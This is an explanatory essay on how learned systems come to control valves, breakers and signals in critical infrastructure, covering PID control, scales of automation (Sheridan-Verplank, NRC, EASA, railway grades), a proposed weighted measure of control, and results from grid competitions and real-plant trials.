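# How quickly learned systems are given direct control of valves, breakers and signals

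## How a decision reaches a valve, a breaker or a signal

Power stations, chemical plants, waterworks and railways depend on valves, circuit breakers, pumps and signals that have to move at the right moment. Engineers call the device that moves them an actuator. For most of the twentieth century, a person or a fairly simple machine following an engineer's rule operated the actuator. Some sites now also use learned systems, meaning software that gets its decision rule from data or from trial and error in a simulator. These systems often only advise, but in some places they move the equipment themselves. The pace of that change matters most in critical systems, where a failure can endanger people or cut off an essential service.

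### One valve

The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a module of its training handbook, uses a lubricating-oil cooler to explain control. Hot oil runs through a bundle of tubes, cold water runs around them, and a valve on the water line sets how much heat the oil loses. The oil has to stay within a certain temperature range for the machinery to run well.

In principle, an operator could do this by hand by reading the oil temperature, comparing it with the target (the setpoint) to work out the error, and turning the valve. *Process Controls* explains that delay makes this difficult. The tube walls, the water and the oil all store heat, so the temperature responds late. An operator who sees no change after a minute may open the valve further, and a few minutes later the oil is too cold.

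So plants hand the job to a controller. A transmitter measures the temperature, the controller computes a valve position, and the valve moves. At this bottom layer the PID controller dominates, as Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, note. Its name stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of its rule:

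u = K × [ e + (1/Tᵢ) × ∫e dt + T_d × de/dt ]

Here u is the valve opening, e is how many degrees the oil is above its setpoint, and K, Tᵢ and T_d are constants that an engineer picks. If K is 4 percent of valve travel per degree, an error of 3 degrees immediately adds 12 percent to the opening. If Tᵢ is two minutes and the error stays at 3 degrees for two minutes, the integral term adds another 12 percent. This is how the controller removes a persistent offset. The derivative term opens the valve a little more while the temperature is climbing.

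*FOUNDATION Fieldbus Function Blocks*, a textbook chapter on one digital standard for plant instruments, shows that the whole control calculation can run on modest hardware inside the transmitter or the valve's positioner, once a second in its example. Each measurement carries a status of good, bad or uncertain, and engineers can configure the controller to hold its last good output when a sensor fails.

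### Above the controller, and beside it

The operator watches all this through the plant control system. NIST, the US standards institute, describes two main types in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A distributed control system (DCS) runs a single site, such as a refinery. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) covers equipment spread over a wide area, such as a pipeline or a power grid. A SCADA control centre may poll each field site every five seconds or only once a minute. With either type, an operator can change the oil setpoint, or switch the controller to manual and position the valve directly.

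Many plants have another layer in between, called advanced process control (APC). It coordinates PID controllers that would otherwise work against each other. The oil cooler, for example, probably shares its water supply with other coolers, so opening one valve reduces the flow to the rest, and their PID controllers, each of which receives only its own temperature, respond by opening their valves further. McKinsey's *AI: The next frontier of performance in industrial processing plants* describes such controllers as "fighting". APC usually contains a model of the plant, fitted to measurements, that predicts how each move will affect several variables, and it sends the PID controllers setpoints chosen to work together. APC needs constant upkeep, and McKinsey reports that at some sites less than 10 percent of the installed applications remain active and maintained. A count of installations would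 therefore include systems that were given control but no longer have it.

An interlock is separate from all of these and stops or isolates equipment when a measurement crosses a hard limit. On the oil cooler, it might shut the machine down when the oil gets dangerously hot. One version, which NIST calls a safety instrumented system, has its own sensors, logic and actuators, often fully independent, so that a fault in ordinary control cannot disable it. Some vendors now sell control and safety in one product, which still has to meet the same safety standard. An interlock protects only against crossing the limits that someone has set, but when it works, a controller that mishandles the cooling valve causes an expensive shutdown instead of a wrecked bearing.

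Commands reach breakers and signals through similar chains, but often with no intermediate layer to smooth out a bad command. A valve can be 43 percent open, and a PID controller adjusts it to reach the temperature a person has picked, whereas a breaker is either open or closed. Checks on breakers and signals therefore have to come before the command or from separate protection. On a railway, for example, interlocking logic prevents a clear signal for a track that another train occupies.

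### Four ways in

A learned system can join the chain at four points. The point furthest from the valve is forecasting, where a model trained on past operation displays a prediction on the operator's screen, such as that the oil will reach 52 degrees in twenty minutes. Nothing moves unless somebody chooses to act. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists plant-floor uses that are mostly close to this one, such as spotting anomalies and predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

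One step closer to direct control is advisory mode, in which the system recommends an action, such as opening the cooling valve to 60 percent or lowering the setpoint by two degrees, and a person approves it or carries it out. This can be valuable. McKinsey describes a copper mine whose operators believed they were processing three types of ore until a learned model identified seven. A new operating recipe then raised production by more than 10 percent in under six months. This is a consultancy's account of its own success, so the gain may be overstated. But if good advice can produce gains of that size, the economic case for removing the person depends on how much more direct control would add.

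Next, the system can write a setpoint. It changes the oil target from 46 to 44 degrees without anyone's approval, and the PID controller moves the valve as before. Bloor and colleagues describe a design like this, in which a system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for good results) sets an economic schedule while a conventional controller beneath it keeps the process within its constraints.

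Finally, the system can command the actuator directly, sending "60 percent open" to the valve and bypassing the PID controller. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, built a learned agent that computes chilled-water valve positions for hotel cooling every five minutes. So far it has run only in shadow, where the software logs each proposed position but never executes it. In safety-critical plants, letting a learning agent drive actuators directly is "rarely acceptable", according to Electronic Design's *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026). One technical reason, given by Bloor and colleagues, is that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee a stable loop, and its usual methods for handling constraints satisfy them only on average, which is not good enough for most engineering systems.

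The connections for both kinds of control are old. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), an instrument maker's manual, describes a "remote cascade" mode, in which an outside computer supplies the setpoint, and a "remote output" mode, in which it supplies the valve position. A plant with controllers of this type can let a learned system in without new valve hardware, as long as the system is connected and someone is willing to change a setting.

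Writing setpoints and commanding actuators both count as closed loop here, because the system's output reaches the equipment without a person acting each time. In the older sense used by control engineers, any feedback loop is closed, including the PID loop on the oil cooler. What McKinsey calls "open-loop" recommendations go to a person rather than straight to the equipment, but the PID controller's feedback loop is still running.

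Two arrangements don't fit this scheme well. In the first, a learned system leaves the setpoint alone and adjusts the constants K, Tᵢ and T_d. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) treats this supervisory tuning as a separate role from direct control, and Electronic Design calls it one of the most practical industrial uses, since the existing controller and its safety certification stay in place. If nobody approves each adjustment, it should be counted with setpoint writing, because it changes how the valve moves. The second is the soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity too slow or too costly to measure directly. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, judge soft sensing to be the most widespread industrial use of machine learning. A soft sensor doesn't select actions, but when a PID controller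 takes its estimate as input, an error in the estimate moves the valve as surely as a bad command would. A count should list these cases separately.

### Automatic does not mean learned

"Automatic" describes whether a person or a machine acts, and "learned" describes where the rule for acting came from. People often confuse the two, which leads to most of the imprecise claims about "AI-run" infrastructure.

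The PID controller on the oil cooler is automatic but has no learned components. The same is true of a protective relay, which opens a breaker when it detects a fault. NIST notes that such devices usually have local programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. Railway control systems can also use fixed logic to stop a train before it enters a flooded section, and most driverless trains run on rules that engineers wrote and can inspect line by line. Machines have had this kind of authority for a long time, partly because people are too slow for some of the work.

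A neural network that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand is the reverse case, because it is learned but doesn't control any equipment. The second model in the hotel system, which predicts air temperatures, has also never moved a valve. Its average error for the large air-handling units was 0.37 °C over a three-month replay of recorded data.

APC falls between earlier automation and learned systems. Its plant model comes from data, but engineers choose the form of the model, the objective and the limits, and an optimiser they wrote recalculates the best move at each step. Lawrence and colleagues explain that a reinforcement-learning controller instead does most of its computing beforehand, which produces a trained function that turns measurements into actions. It seems reasonable to treat conventional APC as earlier automation and to reserve "learned" for systems whose model or decision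 rule comes mainly from training. However, McKinsey reports that some APC vendors have begun using AI to make their process models more accurate. An APC application that already has permission to write setpoints could therefore become a learned one through a software update, without anyone deciding to give a learned system control, and such a change is unlikely to be announced.

### What a grant of authority contains

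Permission to act is rarely all or nothing. Direct actuation authority is a standing permission for a learned system to work in closed loop within stated limits. Describing a particular grant means specifying what the system may command, within which bounds and for how long, and who can stop it and how quickly.

Much of this already exists as ordinary controller settings. In the Rosemount manual, a list of permitted modes determines whether an outside computer may supply a setpoint, a valve position or neither. Other settings fix the operating bounds, which are the highest and lowest setpoint, how fast the setpoint may change, and the highest and lowest output. For the oil cooler, they might allow any setpoint between 42 and 48 degrees, changing by no more than one degree a minute. Another setting determines what happens when the outside computer stops sending updates. *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*,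 a user-forum thread about Emerson's DeltaV control system, explains that the controller leaves remote mode if the remote value does not change within a set time.

Ali and colleagues add restrictions meant for a learned system. Their software limits each valve movement to 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, so the agent would need at least 50 minutes to close a fully open valve. The software writes only to units with the status "live". A unit can move from shadow to active status on an operator's order, or automatically after at least five hours with a predicted violation rate below 0.40. The software demotes it if the measured rate reaches 0.60. Those thresholds may suit a hotel but would be far too permissive for a turbine bearing. Systems described as "in closed loop" can differ greatly in how much control they have.

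Duration matters because a two-week trial with an engineer standing by gives the system less authority than open-ended control through nights and holidays. Pressing the button is the shortest part of stopping the system. An operator may need ten minutes to notice that the oil is drifting, one second to switch to manual, and several more minutes to wait for the stored heat to leave the tubes. The total has to be shorter than the time the process takes to reach a dangerous limit. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The right to take over may therefore be of little use without a good alarm.

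Status labels are poor evidence that a learned system controls a device. During development of the hotel system, tests found that 78 of 104 units were labelled active while the interface sent no commands. An outsider reading the status screen would have counted 78 valves under learned control when there were none.

### Why the speed matters, and what would answer the question

Closed-loop control may save fuel and labour and keep a process steadier than a tired person can. It may also cause new kinds of accidents, or leave a plant dependent on software that few of its staff understand. CISA lists the erosion of manual skills among the risks, since operators who rarely run the equipment themselves may struggle when the system fails. A slower shift leaves more time to find out which effects are larger, but it delays any benefits.

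The speed of adoption should be measured one sector at a time, as the share of sites where a learned system acts without approval on given dates. For refineries, this could be the share in a country that had at least one learned system writing setpoints without approval in 2024, compared with the share in 2026. The measure should separate setpoint writing from direct commands to actuators, and include how wide the system's bounds are and the fraction of operating hours it is switched on. It should exclude shadow trials and advice, although an operator who accepts every recommendation unread has in practice given the system control. A forecast should give the same measure for a later date, worded so that somebody can check it. A single figure for all of industry would be close to useless because it would average uses as different as hotel air conditioning and nuclear reactors.

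## Scales and measures of who decides and who acts

Any count of sites where a learned system acts without approval depends on where the line between advising and acting is drawn. Researchers and regulators have drawn that line since the 1970s, mostly with numbered scales that run from full human control to none. They didn't all draw it in the same place, so a system can count as acting on one scale and advising on another, and two people who honestly count the same plants can get different totals.

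### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale came out of work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people on the surface could control the arms and sensors of an undersea vehicle, and how much of that work a computer could take over. In the wording that later papers usually reproduce, their levels are:

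1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
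10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The shift from advice to action comes between levels 5 and 6. A level 5 system acts only after somebody agrees, while a level 6 system acts unless somebody objects, so only the level 6 system will act if the operator has left the room. The machine acts at each of levels 7 to 9, which differ only in how it reports what it did.

*Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook, explains that the two researchers wanted to counter a popular belief that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but the 1978 report was not meant to give any. Sheridan later said he was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels.

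One problem with a single number is that it has to cover several kinds of work, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. When an operator types in the setpoint for the oil cooler, only the selection is manual, because a transmitter acquires the information, a forecasting model might analyse it, and the PID controller implements the choice. If the operator then hands over the choice of setpoint, only the selection function changes, and a single grade would not show which function that was.

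Soft sensors also fit this split, under acquiring or analysing information. But the four-function model has no single point at which advice becomes action. A system works in closed loop only if the machine both selects the action and implements it, so a grade on either function alone can't establish that the loop is closed.

### The regulators' versions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 lists a shorter scale of five "notional" levels. At Level 0, a plant uses no AI. Level 1, "insight", covers optimisation, operating guidance and business automation that would not affect plant safety, security or control. At Level 2, "collaboration", an algorithm makes recommendations that could affect plant safety, security or control, and a person vets each one and carries it out. At Level 3, "operation", the algorithm makes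 decisions and conducts operations under human oversight. At Level 4, it operates, controls and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight.

Here the line falls between Levels 2 and 3, but the wording doesn't cover a system that executes a move after the operator clicks "approve". Such a system does more than Level 2 describes, because the person no longer carries out the action, and less than Level 3, because the person still decides. The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is also a problem, because it depends on what is at stake and not on who acts. A learned system that ran the air conditioning in a nuclear plant's office block without anyone's approval would fit the description of Level 1, since it is optimisation with no effect on plant safety, but not the level's subtitle, which refers to human decision-making with a machine's assistance.

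The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) scale has three levels, each with an A and a B step. At Level 1 the system augments a person's abilities (1A) or helps the person choose a decision or action (1B). At Level 2 it cooperates with the person (2A) or collaborates as a partner (2B). At Level 3 it has full authority to decide and act, with a person safeguarding the operation (3A) or with nobody supervising (3B). EASA (2024) extended its machine learning guidance from Level 1 to Level 2, and a proposed revision from EASA (2026) explores Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning.

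EASA separates Level 1 from Level 2 by who implements the action. At Level 1 the user implements everything. At Level 2 the system can select and implement actions by itself, while the user keeps full oversight and can override it at any time. Level 2A also includes systems that only carry out the user's decisions, such as an assistant that configures an aircraft for landing, so a system that acts after the user clicks to approve is already at Level 2.

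The boundaries between the higher levels depend on how closely a person is monitoring the system. EASA's example of level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the human pilot and can renegotiate the division of work in flight. Its example of level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

Railways have used a scale of this sort for longer. The international standard for urban rail, IEC 62290, defines grades of automation from 0 to 4. At grade 0 a driver runs the train on sight. At grade 1 the driver still drives, but a protection system brakes the train if it goes too fast or passes a stop signal. At grade 2 the train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab starts it and handles problems. At grade 3 the train has an attendant on board but no driver, and at grade 4 it needs no staff on board.

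On the railway scale, the system begins to act in ordinary driving at grade 2. At grade 1 it also brakes in an emergency without approval, but this works like an interlock. A display that only advises the driver on speed leaves the train at grade 1. The railway scale has a practical advantage over the others because an outsider can see which staff are on board.

### One controller, six grades

Suppose a learned system writes the setpoint for the oil cooler every five minutes and can choose any value between 42 and 48 degrees. The new value appears on the operator's screen, and the operator can switch to manual at any time.

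*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the levels of self-driving cars into a scale for AI agents in general, from L0, a hard-coded task, to L5, full autonomy in all conditions. At L1, a tool makes suggestions and changes nothing until the user approves. At L2, it acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks. At L3, it has full autonomy in some conditions but may ask a person to take over. At L4, it has continuous autonomy within constraints, and a person can override it. Mirsky's example of L4 is a warehouse robot inside a fenced building, which is quite similar to a controller inside operating bounds.

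| Scale | Where action without approval begins | A system that acts after a click | The oil-cooler controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, four functions | No single line | Selection partly manual, implementation automatic | High on all four |
| NRC, 0 to 4 | Level 3 | Between Levels 2 and 3 | Level 3, if the cooler matters to safety or control |
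| EASA, 1A to 3B | Level 2A | Level 2A | Level 2A |
| Railway grades, 0 to 4 | Grade 2 | No equivalent | Grade 2, by analogy |
| Mirsky, L0 to L5 | L2 | L1 | L4 |

The same controller is at the second-highest level of Mirsky's scale and the third of EASA's six levels. Both grades are correct because EASA reserves its upper levels for systems that people barely supervise, while a system reaches Mirsky's upper levels by working continuously without help.

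Small changes to the arrangement affect the grades differently. If the software waits sixty seconds for a veto, the controller drops to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the new setpoint appears only in a log that the operator has to open, the controller rises to level 8. Neither change would affect its NRC level. If the company cuts its control-room staff so that one operator covers sixty such loops and responds only to alarms, the controller is close to EASA level 3A. Staff cuts could therefore raise a sector's average EASA level without any change to the software.

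Whether an operator must approve each action matters even more when counting systems. A count of every system at EASA's Level 2 or above would include plants that require this approval, while a count starting at the NRC's Level 3 would probably exclude them. EASA's choice is defensible because an operator who approves two hundred actions a shift may not be judging any of them. But the operator can still refuse any action, and refusals leave a record, so plants that require approval belong in a separate column.

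Averaging levels is also misleading, because they are ranks and the steps between them are not equal. On the oldest scale, moving from 5 to 6 means the system no longer needs a person's consent to act, while moving from 7 to 8 means only that it reports its actions when asked instead of every time. A sector average of 6.5 could therefore come from many different mixes of levels.

### What a level leaves out

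Most of the scales ignore whether a system is learned. Sheridan and Verplank's would place a plain PID controller about as high as a learned one, and a driverless train gets the same railway grade whether or not its control system is learned. Mirsky's scale, by contrast, rates decision-making, so it puts a factory robot arm that repeats a fixed sequence at L0, even though the arm moves equipment constantly. L0 therefore doesn't imply that a person is doing the work.

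EASA and the NRC deal with this through definitions. EASA's current guidance covers data-driven systems and leaves certified rule-based algorithms to the existing rules. The NRC distinguishes automation, which follows preset rules, from autonomy, in which training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. Its example of automation is a reactor protection system, which actuates when a measurement passes a fixed limit. Taken literally, the NRC's definition would exclude the oil-cooler controller, because an engineer fixed the five-minute timing and only the choice of setpoint came from training. Leaving such a system out of a count of learned control would be strange, so whether training determines the action should matter more than whether it determines the timing.

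The levels don't measure how wide the bounds are. The controller would get the same grades if it could move the setpoint only between 45.9 and 46.1 degrees, where it could do little harm or good. Bounds also apply to the conditions in which a system may run. EASA expects developers to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions for which they built the learned component, and to monitor for inputs outside it. A controller for a cooler that has data only from steady running might have to hand back control at every start-up, which is often when a plant most needs attention.

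The levels on these scales don't record how much of the time a system is on. A learned system that runs for forty hours a year has the same level as one that runs for eight thousand if both have the same permission. Many advanced process control applications fall out of use after installation, so this is a serious gap for anyone trying to measure a trend.

Of the things these scales omit, regulators have worked most on how serious a wrong command would be. EASA keeps this separate from the AI level by giving each system an assurance level based on how critical it is. For supervised learning (training on labelled examples), EASA will initially accept no learned component that contains items at the two most demanding assurance levels for airborne equipment. The limit is stricter still for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. Parasuraman and colleagues also keep severity separate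 from the level of automation, treating the severity of the consequences as a criterion for choosing the level. The NRC partly merges the two, which makes its Level 1 awkward. Keeping them separate seems better for measurement, because giving a system more authority over office cooling calls for a different response from giving it more authority over a reactor.

Finally, a level describes what the arrangement permits, which may differ from what people do. In a reply to Kaber, another human factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of this type may not describe how operators act in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained artificial tasks towards the problems of real operating environments. In the oil-cooler case, the grade would be the same whether an operator with full power to override never used it or switched the system off every night.

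### An index for whole infrastructures

Some researchers have tried to replace levels with continuous numbers. Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, proposes an Autonomy Index for the degree to which authority over operations has passed from people to AI:

AIx = (D + E + R + M) / 4

D is decision independence, the proportion of operational decisions that go ahead without human override. E is execution autonomy, or how far the system carries out its own conclusions. R is real-time responsiveness through feedback, and M is the system's ability to modify its own model. Each ranges from 0 to 1.

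A second number, the Infrastructure Coupling Coefficient, is meant to capture how deeply AI is embedded:

ICC = Eₚ × Dₚ × Pₚ

The three factors are penetration of energy infrastructure, dependence on data infrastructure, and embedding in physical systems. Nogay multiplies AIx by ICC to get a "technological transition potential" (TTP), and argues that AI becomes a new general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, when TTP passes a threshold.

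Nogay promises relative positions rather than precise values, but then gives figures to two decimal places in a table. Smart grids get an AIx of 0.65 and an ICC of 0.75, with a product of 0.49. Manufacturing gets 0.80 on both, with a product of 0.64, and finance gets 0.80 and 0.50, with a product of 0.40. Nogay says these figures are illustrative, not measurements. The threshold has no stated value, so nobody can check the table's classification of manufacturing as having already made the transition and smart grids as near it.

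The formula also works poorly for some simple cases. A PID controller that nobody overrides would score 1 on decision independence, execution and feedback, and 0 on self-modification, giving it an Autonomy Index of 0.75, higher than the figure for smart grids. Yet Nogay expects early computing to score about zero because it had no independent decision logic. A system that only gives advice but retrains itself every night could score 0.25 from self-modification alone, although by Nogay's definition purely advisory systems should score zero.

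Multiplying the scores causes a different problem in the coupling coefficient. A waterworks that depends heavily on learned control might score 0.9 for data and 0.9 for physical embedding, but only 0.1 for energy infrastructure because it isn't part of the energy system. Its ICC would be 0.08, which is strangely low for an installation that a city relies on for drinking water.

Nogay then assumes that both numbers follow S-shaped growth curves, with regulation and safety requirements limiting how high autonomy can go. This may be right, but it is an assumption, so it is not evidence of how quickly learned systems are given control. The useful part is the idea that autonomy should count for more where more depends on it.

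### A share that a plant could compute

A plant could apply that idea with its own logs. The measure here is this reference's own illustration and not an established standard:

D(t) = Σ wᵢdᵢ(t) / Σ wᵢ

For each unit i, dᵢ(t) is the share of operating time during period t in which a learned system acts on the unit in closed loop. The weight wᵢ stands for how bad a wrong command to that unit could be. D(t) is 0 if learned systems never act and 1 if they act on every unit all the time. (It has nothing to do with the D in Nogay's index.)

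The time share is easier to determine than the weights, which take judgement. If a boiler runs for 4,000 hours in a year and accepts commands from a learned system during 2,400 of them, d is 0.6. The log has to record commands that the equipment accepted, not just a status label. Engineers could base the weights on the worst outcome that the interlocks would fail to prevent.

An invented chemical site has ten units, each with a weight. Office cooling, warehouse ventilation, the cooling-tower fans and compressed air have 1 each. Wastewater aeration, tank heating and solvent recovery have 2 each. The boiler and the oil cooler on the main compressor have 10 each, and the reactor has 20. The weights add up to 50.

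| Year | Learned systems in closed loop (share of operating time) | Σ wᵢdᵢ | D(t) | Units | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office cooling (0.5) | 0.5 | 1.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | All four units of weight 1 (0.9 each) | 3.6 | 7.2% | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | The same four (0.9 each) and all three units of weight 2 (0.5 each) | 6.6 | 13.2% | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | The same four (0.9 each) and the boiler (0.6) | 9.6 | 19.2% | 5 | 1 |
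| 5 | The same four (0.9 each) | 3.6 | 7.2% | 4 | 1 |

A count of sites reaches 1 in the first year, because a learned system controls some office air conditioning, and stays there. It misses both the handover of the boiler in year 4 and its reversal a year later. A count of units does better but moves in the wrong direction in year 4. It falls from seven to five, because the site ends learned control of three fairly harmless units and grants it over a dangerous one, while D(t) rises by nearly half.

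The error can also go the other way. Suppose there are twenty identical sites like this one, and only the first uses learned control, at its year 4 level. The following year, ten of the others put a learned system in charge of office cooling half the time, and nothing else changes. The share of sites with learned control, which a press release would naturally report, jumps from 5 percent to 55 percent, while D(t) across all twenty rises from 0.96 percent to 1.46 percent.

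D(t) is only as reliable as its weights. If the boiler's weight were 5 instead of 10, D(t) would be equal in years 3 and 4, and with a weight below 5 the trend would reverse. A real safety study might give the reactor a weight of 1,000 instead of 20, which would put D(t) under 1 percent in year 4 and keep it low until someone handed over control of the reactor. Anyone computing D(t) should fix the weights before looking at the trend and publish them with the unweighted shares.

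It also seems worthwhile to calculate D(t) separately for setpoint writing and for direct commands to actuators. Each unit's term could then be multiplied by the fraction of the unit's safe range that the learned system is free to use. If the system in year 4 could use only a tenth of the boiler's range, it would add 0.6 to the sum instead of 6. A single percentage would still not show when the system was off. If operators take over for every start-up and every storm, a d of 0.9 means that the learned system handled the easiest nine-tenths of the year.

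## Experiments with learned controllers and their supervisors

Engineers usually test a learned system before it gets control of a breaker or a valve, first in a simulator and sometimes on the equipment itself. The results depend on what they compare the system with, because a controller that does better than no controller may still do worse than the engineer's existing rule or the operator on shift.

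### Simulated power grids

Much of the evidence on power grids comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that began in 2019. Each team's software controls a simulated transmission grid in five-minute steps. If a line carries too much current for too long, protective equipment disconnects it and the power shifts to other lines, which may then overload. The software can reroute power cheaply by changing how lines connect inside a substation, or at greater cost by changing how much the power stations generate. A run ends early if customers lose supply.

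The 2019 grid had 20 lines and 5 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), while the 2020 grid had 59 lines and 22 generators. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the later of two competitions held in 2020. The competition had two tracks of 24 simulated weeks each. In one, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable power varied. A week scored 0 if the software did no better than doing nothing, 80 if it kept the grid running to the end, and up to 100 if it also cut operating costs.

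A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. These were good scores for the time, but nine of the 24 weeks in the first track went unfinished, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is high.

The runner-up in the renewables track was a simple expert system that used no learning and scored 49.32. It simulated actions from a list of 200 and picked a good one. A similar system scored 41.38 in the other track, so learning seems to have helped more there. Every team in the top ten, including those with learned agents, simulated candidate actions before picking one.

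The task is now close to solved on the small 2019 grid. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, adapted AlphaZero, a board-game method that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Their agent survived an average of 98.43 percent of a four-week run, compared with 91.80 percent for the best earlier learned method they tested and 10.5 percent for doing nothing. A version that searched without learned guidance still survived about 90 percent.

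The newest result goes further in that direction, with a controller that has no learned decision rule. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes this controller, built for the 2026 competition, which used a grid of 186 lines and 62 generators. At each step it generates candidate actions with standard power-flow formulas and optimisation, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and applies the one with the lowest predicted cost. It completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test.

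The same team had tried adding three learned components. One proposed extra actions but did not detectably improve the score. Another ranked the candidate actions and only matched the hand-written ranking. A third chose actions directly and did worse after training than before. The team limits its conclusion to the models it tried, but the result is striking because the competition was set up to encourage reinforcement learning.

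The organisers schedule an attack about every 32 hours in each of three regions, so the 19 failures in 208 weeks, which would be terrible for a real grid, are not an estimate of how often one would black out. The controller also benefits from a rule that cancels an attack if one of the region's attackable lines is already out of service. It deliberately keeps one such line open in each region, which cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 over 764 practice weeks. Without this tactic it still completed 679 of those weeks, compared with 706 with it and 152 for doing nothing, so most of its performance doesn't depend on the tactic. On a real grid, keeping a line open would mostly just reduce spare capacity.

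We can infer fairly little from these results about how soon learned systems will operate real breakers. Speed of computation is no longer an obstacle, since 99 percent of this controller's decisions took less than 0.77 seconds. One remaining obstacle is that the software can test each move on a very good model of the grid it is running, which a control room can't count on having. Another is that earlier work mostly assumed a single controller, while control of real grids is often divided among several, as Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARL2Grid-TR*. If a utility did automate switching, it could apparently use ordinary optimisation, and that system should not be counted as learned.

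### Trials on real equipment

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) showed in live experiments at two commercial facilities that reinforcement learning could work outside a simulator. The team came from Google and DeepMind, which had already worked on cooling Google's own data centres, and ran the experiments with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. The agent used about 9 percent less energy than a working industrial controller at one site and 13 percent less at the other. That comparison makes the figures more useful than a simulated score, but they are also harder to measure because the weather and the number of people in a building vary.

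The second trial was on a tokamak, a machine that uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, in place. Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network in a simulator and then let it set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils on a research tokamak in Lausanne, 10,000 times a second. The network held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once. Engineers usually design a set of separate controllers for this task and have to rework them for each new shape.

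The network sent 10,000 commands a second directly to the actuators, too many for a person to approve, so this was fully closed-loop control. But each experiment lasted a few seconds at most, on a machine built for experiments. This gave the network less authority than software has when it chooses an office building's water temperature for a whole summer.

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Control* (2025) describes a more recent trial that is closer to everyday industry. It covers a beverage factory's cleaning system, which pumps chemicals through the pipes and must keep the flow at or above 1.5 litres a second. The developers trained several cooperating agents in simulation and ran more than 37 stress-test campaigns on the plant. The flow varied by 2.9 to 5.3 percent around its average, compared with an industry standard of 10 percent. This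 comparison is weak because the factory's previous controller may also have beaten the standard.

The agents have run the cleaning autonomously in production since July 2025, and the trial data cover July to December 2025. This plant therefore had almost no delay between showing that the system worked and giving it control. This is evidence that the delay can be short when a failure would mostly ruin a batch of drinks. But it comes from only one plant, and developers whose systems never got past the trial stage have less reason to write about them.

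The developers also report no safety violations over hundreds of production cycles. Suppose that means 300 cycles. If each cycle had an independent 1 percent chance of a violation, the chance of 300 clean cycles would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The record therefore makes a violation rate above 1 in 100 unlikely, but it doesn't rule out 1 in 200. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean cycles, or 50 years at 300 cycles every six months.

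When a rare equipment failure could kill someone, no trial of reasonable length can show whether a learned controller is safe enough. Whoever grants control has to rely partly on simulation and interlocks, or accept a risk that nobody has measured. I expect this to delay direct control most where failures are worst, although a company under enough cost pressure could accept the risk.

In some plants, a learned controller could help most during the hours that are hardest for operators. Ahmed, Azzalin and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Manufacturing*, designed a reinforcement-learning agent to set the power of a 25-metre steel furnace at a forge in Karlskoga, Sweden. In normal production, a fixed recipe sets the power and operators make small adjustments. When the line stops, the furnace has to keep the steel rods warm by moving them back and forth between heating coils, which leaves them with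 hot and cold stripes. Operators sometimes give up, unload the rods and start over. An agent that handled only normal production would add little at this forge, so a trial that skipped the stoppages would miss most of the benefit and probably most of the danger.

### General-purpose models as controllers

The systems above each learned one job, but a general-purpose language model doesn't need to be trained for a specific job, which could save months of work on each installation. The results of putting such models in charge of physical equipment are improving fast, though the idea seemed rather silly until recently.

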